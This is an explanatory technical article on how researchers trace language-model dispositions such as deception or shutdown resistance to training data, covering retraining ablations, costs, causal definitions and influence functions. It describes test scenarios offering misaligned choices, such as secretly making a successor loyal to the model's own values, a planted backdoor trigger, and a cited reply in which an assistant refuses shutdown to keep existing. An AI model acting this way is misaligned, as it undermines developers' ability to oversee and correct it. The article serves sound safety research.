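# Tracing a language model's dispositions to its training data without retraining it from scratch

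## Training stages, dispositions and the cost of retraining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers start with a network whose settings are random, feed it an enormous quantity of text, and adjust the settings to improve its predictions. The finished model's behavior depends heavily on that text. When a model flatters its users, deceives them, or resists shutdown, safety researchers would like to know which training data caused the behavior. The obvious test is to remove the suspected data and train the model again. Few people can afford to do this with a large model, so researchers use cheaper substitutes, which are hard to judge without knowing how training proceeds and what the full test involves.

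### The stages of training

A model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a model whose adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights, are together written $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

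The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that followed. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Optimisers used in practice refine this rule. Developers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can resume training from it, on different data if they choose, and most of the experiments that need little compute depend on this.

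Most companies publish little about their data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. At 8 million tokens a batch, the larger model took a little under 700,000 steps. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and included some instructions and worked reasoning. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents.

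At this point the model is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet a dependable assistant. Post-training makes it one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In preference training, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward strengthens the good ones. Olmo 3 went through these three stages in that order.

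### What a disposition is and how to measure one

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many different prompts. One conversation does not establish a disposition, since the model may answer differently when someone rewords the question or asks it again. Much of the literature calls this tendency a "propensity" and contrasts it with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test suite of about 5,800 scenarios, distinguishes what models can do from what they would do if given dangerous tools, and reports that propensity is only weakly related to general capability.

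The usual measurement is a rate. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had a language model write 4,174 short scenarios based on texts about AI safety. Each offers two actions, one aligned (roughly, what the system's developers would want) and one misaligned but useful for many possible goals. In one of them the model must design its own successor, and can either make it faithful to the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the present model's values. The experimenters put every question in eight formats, four wordings of the surrounding text times two orders of the answers, because small models often favour whichever option stands first. With $N$ questions and $F$ formats, the measured disposition is

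$$r = \frac{1}{NF}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{f=1}^{F} y_{if},$$

where $y_{if}$ is 1 if the model picks the misaligned action on question $i$ in format $f$, and 0 otherwise.

Their unmodified base model scored 45% on the larger group of questions, where choosing at random would score 50%. The score means little until it is compared with another model's score on the same questions. The same average could also come from a model that varies its answer on every scenario or from one that always picks the misaligned action on just under half of them, and one would look for quite different causes in each case. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly objects that most indicators of propensity merely aggregate a tendency. It proposes extending item response theory, the statistics that test designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

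A rate can also be measured from free-form responses instead of two-choice questions. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used 120 prompts that pair a harmful request with a distracting instruction, sampled 100 responses to each, and had another language model count the harmful ones. This is closer to what a user would encounter, but the rate depends on the other model's judgment.

Researchers dispute how well either kind of score predicts what a model will do in real use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about described scenarios are not good grounds for inferring its behavior in deployment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some evidence for this concern, since models that differed clearly on the questions of Tice and colleagues did not show those differences when they acted as agents.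 Tice and colleagues call their own test simplistic and explain that their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. Strictly, then, a claim that certain data caused a disposition is a claim that the data changed a particular rate on a particular set of tests.

### The pretraining ablation

Suppose somebody suspects that stories about rogue machines make a model readier to deceive. A pretraining ablation tests this directly. The experimenter takes the suspect documents out of the corpus, trains a new model from scratch with all else equal, gives it the same post-training as the original, and compares the two rates. If $D$ is the full training set and $S$ the suspect part, the quantity of interest is

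$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[r(D)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(D \setminus S)\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random choices made in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the documents. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce somewhat different models.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) uses the term "controlled pretraining experiments" for a wider class that also includes changes of architecture or training objective, and praises the approach for its simplicity and rigour. The approach is rigorous because it requires few assumptions. A document may affect behaviour indirectly, by changing how the model learns from later documents or how it responds to post-training months afterwards. The new training run includes all of these effects. Methods that need less compute have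 to approximate them or leave some out, so the ablation serves as the reference test for those methods. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It proposes screening candidate explanations with "unlearning", which tries to erase something from a finished model, and then testing them by retraining or with branches of continued pretraining.

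Tice and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on almost no text about AI. Their keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Deleting these would have shortened the run, so they repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the difference. The filtered model saw about 453 billion distinct tokens in a run of 500 billion, and therefore differs from the original in a little extra repetition as well as in the missing material. Because they tuned the filter to miss as little as possible, it also removed ordinary technical writing about neural networks along with stories about killer robots. The comparison is a sound test of removing what the filter caught, but it does not isolate the effect of the stories.

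### What retraining costs

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data. One run took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are common in AI data centres. At $1.75 an hour, that is roughly $35,000.

If the hours required are proportional to the number of tokens, each billion tokens takes 20,000 ÷ 550, or about 36 hours, and we can estimate each part of the run separately. The last column assumes five seeds for each of two versions of the data, to allow a modest statistical comparison.

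| What one trains | Tokens | H100 hours, one run | H100 hours, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, from random weights | 550 billion | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Midtraining only, from a saved checkpoint | 50 billion | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| A short addition to a finished base model | 1 billion | 36 | 360 |

The assumption is rough. The total of 20,000 hours includes post-training, but this makes little difference because supervised fine-tuning used only about 4 billion tokens and preference training took five hours on six processors. Context length, the amount of text the model can process at once, matters more. It rose from 2,048 tokens to 16,384 during midtraining, and each token takes more computation when the model must relate it to more preceding text. The figures of 1,800 and 36 hours are therefore probably too low. None of these figures includes writing synthetic documents or failed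 runs.

The Olmo 3 figures allow a check of whether training time is proportional to the number of tokens, because the context length stayed the same from pretraining into midtraining. Based on the running times that Ettinger and colleagues report, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 178 H100 hours per billion tokens in pretraining and about 184 in midtraining, including the final evaluations, which is close to proportional. The model has 4.6 times as many parameters as Tice and colleagues' model and took about 4.9 times as much GPU time per token. It also trained on ten times as many tokens, so the whole project, including post-training, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s and cost $2.75 million. Commercial models are larger still, and Tice and colleagues describe their own as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in production.

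A developer who already has the original model needs one more full training run for each suspect body of data, plus further runs to repeat the training with different random seeds. These repeats are the first runs developers cut when money is short. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to train each of their variants more than once, and their error bars show only how much the score varies between the eight question formats. They could not measure how much it would vary between two training runs on the same data, although they cite work that found training fairly stable in this respect. This unmeasured variation is a small concern when the gap in scores is thirty or forty percentage points, but a serious one when it is five.

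Starting from a shared checkpoint makes it practical to repeat the run, but the ten runs in the bottom row of the table would all inherit the same pretraining, so their spread would reflect only chance variation in training on the last billion tokens. The row also leaves out post-training time. If the disposition belongs to the assistant and not to the base model, every variant needs its own post-training, and at 36 hours per billion tokens the supervised part alone would take about 145 hours, four times as long as training on the addition under test.

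### One name for several procedures

The terminology for these late additions is not settled. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training", reportedly, to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024 and finds no agreed definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, also find no agreed definition, and define it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pretraining data. They treat continued pretraining as the limiting case, in which the mix contains no general data.

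Tice and colleagues use "continued pretraining" for training on 1 billion tokens after the end of midtraining, half from new documents and half replayed from earlier training. OpenAI took a model that had finished standard pretraining, trained it only on about 340 million tokens from the same collection of documents, and called this "midtraining". Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, the two labels should be swapped.

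Anthropic's researchers have two names of their own for training a pretrained model on synthetic documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 5 May 2026) calls this stage midtraining and places it between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 8 May 2026) calls it synthetic document fine-tuning and uses it before a stage of training on chat transcripts. The two pieces have three authors in common.

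Here, midtraining means the last planned part of base-model training, in which developers mix in selected data before post-training starts. Continued pretraining means further next-token training after that plan has ended, usually with some earlier data replayed. Published work doesn't use these terms consistently, so the description of each experiment will also state when in training the data was added, how many tokens it contained, and what it was mixed with.

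### The cheaper substitutes

The cheapest method is usually training-data attribution, which scores each training example by its contribution to a behaviour. Influence functions, the best-known family, use gradients and curvature to estimate how the behaviour would change if one example had slightly more or less weight. The next cheapest is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the experimenter trains a finished model on machine-written documents that state or depict something, then checks whether its behaviour changes. A more expensive option is to add documents during midtraining or continued pretraining and then rerun post-training, so that the additions pass through the later stages much as the original data did. The most expensive substitute keeps the full pretraining run but splits its cost across several experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten separate experiments into one run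 of 210 billion tokens by altering 1.8% of the data.

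## Which causal question is being asked

These substitutes differ in what they measure as well as in how much compute they need. Two of them can give different results without either being wrong, because "where did this disposition come from?" can mean several different questions.

Statisticians distinguish such questions with potential-outcomes notation, in which the disposition rate $r(D)$ becomes $Y(D)$, the outcome of training on data $D$. An effect is a difference between two outcomes, $Y(D)-Y(D')$, so a claim about an effect is incomplete unless it specifies both datasets. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) apply this notation to the stages of training and point out the basic difficulty that we observe only one of the two outcomes for any given model. The developer can measure $Y(D)$ for the existing model but has to get $Y(D')$ from a new training run or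 an estimate.

A developer can return to the same starting weights and train on different data, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. But when Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reran stretches of a model's pretraining from the same checkpoint, with the same documents in the same order, they got different results each time. They attribute the differences to noise from distributing the work across processors. It is simplest to treat $Y(D)$ as a fixed number for now and return to the noise later.

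### Removing data and adding data

A pretraining ablation measures the removal effect of a group of documents $S$, which is $Y(D)-Y(D\setminus S)$. The addition effect is $Y(C\cup S)-Y(C)$, where $C$ is a corpus without such documents. Suppose stories about deceptive machines make a model deceptive, but only if other documents have taught it that it is a machine. The stories are necessary, because removing them from an ordinary corpus ends the deception, but they are not sufficient, because adding them to a corpus that lacks the other documents does nothing. Documents can also be sufficient without being necessary, if something else in the corpus would have had the same result.

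Both ideas have a probabilistic form. Let $x$ mean that the documents are in the corpus and $y$ that the trained model shows the disposition above some agreed rate, with $x'$ and $y'$ for the opposites. The definitions in *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), a study of language models' comprehension, then become

$$\mathrm{PN}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad \mathrm{PS}=P(y_{x}\mid x',y').$$

Among training runs that included the documents and produced the disposition, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share that would not have produced it without them. Among runs that had neither, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share that would have produced the disposition if the documents had been added. According to *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), estimating either requires both observational and experimental data, plus an assumption that the cause never prevents the effect. This assumption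 excludes cases where the same stories make one run more deceptive and another less so. Most training experiments estimate only the difference in the disposition's average rate with and without the documents, which doesn't require the assumption.

Nadkarni and colleagues ran both kinds of test on factual knowledge. They took facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and retrained it from the previous checkpoint after replacing every document in the intervening data that mentioned both "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, depending on the model and the point in training. The replaced documents therefore contributed to the learning, but the model could partly learn the facts without them. Accuracy fell to the baseline only when they replaced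 every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the data. In the other test, they moved documents that mentioned both names from the next stretch of data into the current one, and the model learned many of the facts early, though not all.

Some estimates of influence treat the model's response to data as linear, so the predicted effect of adding a group of training examples is the predicted effect of removing it with the sign reversed. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also includes the curvature of the response, which contributes a term with the same sign in both cases, so the two predictions are no longer exact opposites. Adding and removing can differ even when the effects are computed exactly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an image classifier simple enough for exact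 computation and found that ranking the training examples by the effect of deleting each one gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one extra weight.

### When two groups of documents have the same effect

Suppose a corpus $D$ consists of a thousand short stories about deceptive machines (group $A$), a thousand forum posts predicting that AI systems will deceive people (group $B$), and a clean corpus $C$. A model trained on $C$ alone never deceives, but one trained on $C$ plus $A$, $B$, or both deceives in 40% of test situations.

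| Test | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one story | 40 − 40 | 0 |
| Remove all of $A$ | 40 − 40 | 0 |
| Remove all of $B$ | 40 − 40 | 0 |
| Remove $A$ and $B$ | 40 − 0 | 40 points |
| Add $A$ to the clean corpus | 40 − 0 | 40 points |
| Add more stories late, to the model trained on $D$ | 40 − 40, if 40% is a ceiling | 0 |

A developer who removes the stories and sees no change would be wrong to conclude that the deception must come from post-training, even though the experiment was sound. Scoring documents individually doesn't reveal the stories' effect either. If removing all thousand stories changes nothing, removing any one of them should also change nothing, so the scores would sum to zero. (A score based on the loss might not be exactly zero, since the model's probabilities can keep shifting after the rate of deception has stopped rising.) Adding the stories late also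 fails, because the finished model already has the disposition. The stories would have a visible effect on a model trained on $C$, but that model exists only if somebody has already run the full ablation.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the stock example, which Zhang and colleagues mention, two people throw rocks at a bottle, and if either had missed, the other would still have broken it. Accounts of causation in the tradition of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handle such cases by allowing the test for dependence to be made under changed circumstances. The stories count as a cause because the deception would depend on them if the forum posts were absent. To test for this, an experimenter has to remove $A$ from a corpus that already lacks $B$, which requires having thought of $B$.

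Another approach is to average a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could join the corpus. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. If the stories come first they contribute 40 points, and if they come second they contribute none, so their value is 20, as is that of the posts. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) works through a small example in which the training points form clusters. Removing any single point from a cluster of two or more leaves the classifier unchanged, so every such point has a leave-one-out value of zero. The Shapley values are positive, so averaging avoids this false zero, but they shrink as the cluster grows. Computing them exactly also requires a separate training run for every subset, which means 256 runs for eight training points and 1,024 for ten groups of documents.

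For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch without the sentences that supported particular facts. On facts with enough support in the original data, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points in one corpus and 3.2 in another. Redundancy probably explains part of this result. In the first corpus, 52 of 601 facts went from right to wrong, but a net fall of 3.7 points is about 22 facts, so roughly 30 others must have gone from wrong to right. They suggest that this happened because facts compete. With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for example, the model no longer preferred it to "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. In causal inference, interference means that a treatment given to one unit changes the outcome of another. Documents in a corpus are especially prone to it because they all act on the same weights. It is also the main worry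 when several experiments share one training run.

### When the model saw the data, and when the tester measures it

A document's effect on a model may depend on when the model trains on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) therefore labels outcomes with the training step. The effect at checkpoint $c$ of training on a text at step $g$ is $Y_c(g)-Y_c(\infty)$, where $Y_c(g)$ is the model's performance on that text and $Y_c(\infty)$ is what its performance would have been if it had never trained on it. The paper estimates $Y_c(\infty)$ from held-out texts, whose scores show how much the model would have improved anyway. This works for memorisation because each text has its own score. A disposition is a single outcome for the whole corpus, so a single training run contains no untreated group to compare it with.

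Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint numerical noise to some of the training text as a watermark and found that watermarks from late in training were the easiest to detect. Adding documents late may therefore exaggerate the effect the same documents had when they were scattered through pretraining, since the model has had less time to forget them. It may also understate that effect if early stories shape how a model learns from all later text, because documents added at the end have no later text to influence.

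The effect of a document also depends on when it is measured. If removing some documents lowers a base model's rate of deception from 45% to 30%, but both versions deceive 5% of the time after post-training, then the documents had an effect of 15 points on the base model and none on the assistant. Post-training could also bring out a difference that the base models did not show. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a whole training stage as what would change if its updates had not happened but those of every other stage had. A developer can use this to learn that a disposition came from fine-tuning, but not which of the many kinds of data in that stage produced it.

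Reinforcement learning adds a complication: changing the pretraining data changes the answers that the model later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that where a learner affects its own future data, this belongs in the definition of the effect. Write $R(D)$ for the answers that a model pretrained on $D$ goes on to produce during reinforcement learning. There are then two effects of removing $S$:

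$$\underbrace{Y(D,R(D))-Y(D\setminus S,\,R(D\setminus S))}_{\text{total effect}}\qquad \underbrace{Y(D,R(D))-Y(D\setminus S,\,R(D))}_{\text{direct effect}}$$

Rerunning all of post-training gives the total effect of the documents. Reusing the original model's answers saves time but gives only the direct effect, which leaves out any effect the documents had by changing the model's own behaviour during training.

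### How much data

An experiment may show that stories about deceptive machines increase deception but provide little evidence about whether the original corpus contained enough of them to matter. Researchers who create their own documents tend to use many of them, because a large effect is easier to detect. Ideally, they would measure $Y$ across the full range of document counts, or at least at the count in the original corpus.

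The effect of added documents need not be proportional to their number. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted the answers to test questions into the training data and measured how much this inflated the model's score on them. Four repetitions raised the score by about one percentage point and 144 repetitions by 19. Scaling down the larger result in proportion would predict half a point for four repetitions, about half the measured increase. If documents instead had an effect only above some threshold, an experiment could show a clear effect even though the smaller number in the original training data had none. Adding documents late in training and fine-tuning on synthetic documents can both show the direction of an effect, but a claim about the origin of a disposition also depends on how many relevant documents the original training data contained.

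### What the documents say, or merely what they are about

Stories about deceptive AI both mention AI and depict deception, and either could affect the model. Separating the two effects requires a third corpus that discusses AI neutrally. Suppose a model deceives 10% of the time after training on no text about AI, 25% after training on neutral articles about AI, and 30% after training on the same quantity of stories about deceptive AI. The topic then accounts for 15 of the 20 points between the first and last figures, and the depiction of deception accounts for the other 5. Someone who compared only those two figures would attribute all 20 points to the depiction of deception.

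Editing documents can separate the effect of their topic from the effect of what they say about it, whereas deleting them, as Tice and colleagues did, cannot. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues studied a model that matched pronouns to professions better when the sentence fitted a gender stereotype. They found the training documents that mentioned those professions and swapped the stereotyped pronouns for those of the opposite gender, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Retraining on the edited documents reduced the bias. Since the documents were still about the same professions, the pronouns must have been responsible.

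Methods that search for suspect documents can lead to the same confusion. In their work on influence rankings, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger phrase led to wrong answers, but only in certain contexts. They also included harmless examples that paired the phrase with correct answers in other contexts. A search based on similarity wrongly picked out 21% of the harmless examples, twice as many as choosing at random. The best combination they tried, which traced the model's preference for the planted answer through several checkpoints, picked out 0.1%. Removing the tenth of the data that this method ranked highest and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%. In image generators, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that with large training sets, even a training image that closely resembles the output may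 have had little to do with producing it. Similarly, a document about deceptive AI can seem the obvious cause of a model's deception even if it had little to do with it.

### Variation between training runs

Because training is partly random, some of any difference between two models is luck. If the rate varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and one trains $n$ independent models on each of two corpora, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

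$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points, a difference has to exceed about 5.5 points with one run per corpus, or about 2.5 with five runs each, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Testing the same two models on more questions does not lower this threshold, because it reduces a different source of error. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single seed, so some of the facts they saw change from wrong to right might also have changed between two runs on identical data.

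Detecting the effect of a single document would take an impractical number of training runs. If the 2,000 documents in the redundancy example shared the 40 points equally, each would account for 0.02 points, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 77,000 runs per corpus. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that retraining noise often obscures the effect of removing one example, even in much smaller models. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) gives this as a reason to study groups of examples instead.

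Experimenters can reduce the noise by pairing runs so that both start from the same weights and read the shared data in the same order. *LoRIF* (2026) did this to measure the effect of deleting each of 50 examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full training set and 50 models that each left out a different one of these examples. This took 2,550 runs, which was feasible because the model was GPT-2 small and the training set had 1,024 short sequences.

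The sensible target is usually the average effect over runs. A developer can choose the training data but can't control the randomness of the next run, so the average is the best guide to what a change of data will do. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each trained model as a random draw from a distribution determined by the data, and looks for examples whose removal changes any feature of that distribution, including its average. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made the predictions far more variable. A change in variability could matter to a developer about to train a single expensive model. For example, removing certain documents might leave the average rate of deception at 20%, but change the rate in individual runs from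 a consistent 20% to either 0% or 40%.

One good reason to care about a single run is that, after an incident with a deployed model, people want to know what the data did to that model, not to other models the same training process could have produced. *MAGIC* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which all the randomness stays fixed and only the data change. The answer may not hold for the next model trained on the same corpus.

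### Questions to settle before choosing a method

1. Is the aim to learn what removing the data would do, or what adding it would do?
2. Which documents belong together, and what else in the corpus might have the same effect?
3. What will take the place of anything removed, and does the comparison separate the documents' message from their topic?
4. At what point in training did the original model see these data, and will the experiment present them at the same point?
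5. Does the disposition have to appear in the base model or in the finished assistant, and will post-training run afresh for each version?
6. How does the amount of data in the experiment compare with the amount in the original corpus?
7. Is the question about one particular model or about models trained on these data in general? If the latter, how small an effect would still matter, and how many runs would it take to see it?

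## How influence functions and related methods estimate the effect of removing data

An influence function uses a trained model to estimate how it would have behaved without one of its training examples. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to see how much a single observation could change an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Most attribution methods for language models either approximate the formula Koh and Liang used or are designed to correct its faults.

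### Deriving the formula

Suppose the training set contains $N$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and write $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training tries to minimise the average loss

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

Assume for now that it succeeds, and that only one setting of the parameters, $\theta^\star$, achieves the minimum. Give one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters then depend on that weight:

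$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\big[J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta)\big].$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to $-1/N$ removes the example by canceling its term in the average.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

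$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla \ell(z_m,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\theta^\star$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The inverse $H^{-1}$ makes the estimated parameter change small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move there raises the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

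Now choose a measure of behaviour $f(\theta)$, which can be any number that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. By the chain rule, and with $\epsilon=-1/N$, the estimated effect of removing $z_m$ is

$$f(\text{without } z_m)-f(\text{with } z_m)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The three factors are the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. A query is a test case on which one wants to explain the model's behaviour. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

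The sign is easy to get wrong because conventions differ. Koh and Liang reported the effect of adding weight to an example, which puts a minus sign in front of the product, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues report the effect of removing it. If $f$ is the loss on a query, a positive removal effect means the example helped, because the model would do worse without it. If $f$ is the log-probability of a deceptive reply, an example that promotes deception has a negative removal effect. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, also used the log-probability of a reply as $f$. One of their queries asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and in the reply the assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing. They looked for the training sequences that most raised the probability of this reply.

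### An example with one parameter

Take the training data 1, 1, 1, 5, and a "model" that consists of one number $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^\star=2$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, which makes $H=1$, and the gradient for the example 5 is $2-5=-3$. If the behaviour of interest is $\theta$ itself, its gradient is 1, and the formula gives

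$$\tfrac14\times 1\times 1\times(-3)=-0.75.$$

It therefore predicts that removing the 5 moves the optimum from 2 to 1.25. The mean of the remaining numbers is 1.

The formula predicts a change in the right direction but only three quarters of the true size, because it ignores the curvature lost when the example is removed. The three remaining examples supply curvature of $\tfrac34$, and $-0.75\div\tfrac34=-1$, which is the true change. Solving the problem exactly for any weight $\epsilon$ gives $\theta^\star(\epsilon)=(2+5\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. The formula follows the tangent to this curve at $\epsilon=0$, which differs noticeably from the curve at $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$.

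With $N$ examples, the formula captures $(N-1)/N$ of the true change in this model, so the error for a single document in a large corpus is negligible. For a group of documents, the error depends on the fraction of the corpus removed. If the data were 3,000 ones and 1,000 fives, adding up the estimates for all the fives would again predict 1.25 when the answer is 1. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) call this the linearization error in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, and found that it rose sharply as they removed larger shares of a training set.

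The behaviour measure $f$ can also be nonlinear in the model's parameters. Suppose $f$ is the loss on a query with the value 1, which is currently $\tfrac12(2-1)^2=0.5$. The formula predicts that removing the 5 will lower this loss by 0.75, to −0.25, but a squared error cannot be negative, and the true value is 0. The estimates still rank the examples correctly, since removing the 5 lowers the loss and removing a 1 raises it. That ranking may be enough for a search through millions of documents, but a developer who wants to know how much less deceptive a model would have been also needs the size of the change.

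### What the formula computes for a neural network

The derivation assumed that training reaches a unique minimum, but developers stop training large models well before a minimum, and many parameter settings would fit the data equally well. The loss is flat along the directions that connect these settings, so some eigenvalues of $H$ (the amounts of curvature along its principal directions) are zero, and $H$ has no inverse. Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues are also negative, so the formula can move the parameters in the wrong direction.

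The usual fix is to replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. With the usual loss functions, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Adding $\lambda I$ increases the curvature in every direction by a small positive number $\lambda$, called damping, so the sum is always invertible.

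Bae and colleagues showed that the repaired formula approximates the answer to a different problem. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training actually stopped and $h(\theta,x_i)$ the model's predictions on training input $x_i$. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

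$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a penalty that is zero when the new predictions match those of the finished model and grows as they move apart. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. With $\epsilon=-1/N$, the solution is the finished model adjusted to do worse on $z_m$ while changing as little else as possible. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, describes how this solution varies with $\epsilon$.

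To see how much the substitution mattered, they trained a range of networks, removed one random example at a time, and compared the influence estimates with several kinds of retraining. For five networks that classify handwritten digits, the rank correlation with retraining from the original starting weights was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates did not usefully predict the results of retraining. The rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.52 for one network and between 0.76 and 0.99 for the others. Retraining noise probably explains some of the disagreement, but the estimates matched retraining for logistic regression, where the assumptions of the derivation hold. In a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the largest source of discrepancy was stopping training before it had converged.

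Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions correctly estimate the PBRF, rather than the quantity people thought they were estimating, and that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They add that retraining an unfinished model without an example mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of training for longer. This defence is reasonable for cleaning a dataset but weaker for tracing a disposition, because the PBRF resembles erasing a document from a finished model more than never having trained on it. If, early in training, stories about machines shaped how a model came to represent AI systems, a small adjustment at the end might not reveal it. Grosse and colleagues likewise expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal workings during training. The PBRF has nevertheless remained the standard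 reinterpretation of influence functions. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), introduces it as the remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice.

### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $G$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by using an algorithm called LiSSA, which approximates the product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ through repeated small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of corrections, and the whole process must be repeated for every new query. But because this product is computed first, scoring each training example then takes only its gradient and a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers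 and adds up the results.

**Gradient similarity** ignores curvature by replacing $G+\lambda I$ with the identity matrix. The reasoning is that one training step on $z_m$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta)$, and therefore changes $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta)$. TracIn (2020) adds up such terms over several checkpoints. Gradient similarity needs no fitting, but a direction in which nearly all text produces large gradients can dominate the scores. In an 810-million-parameter language model, Grosse and colleagues found that the sequences ranked highest by a plain dot product had no noticeable connection to the query, while those ranked highest with a curvature correction clearly shared words with it.

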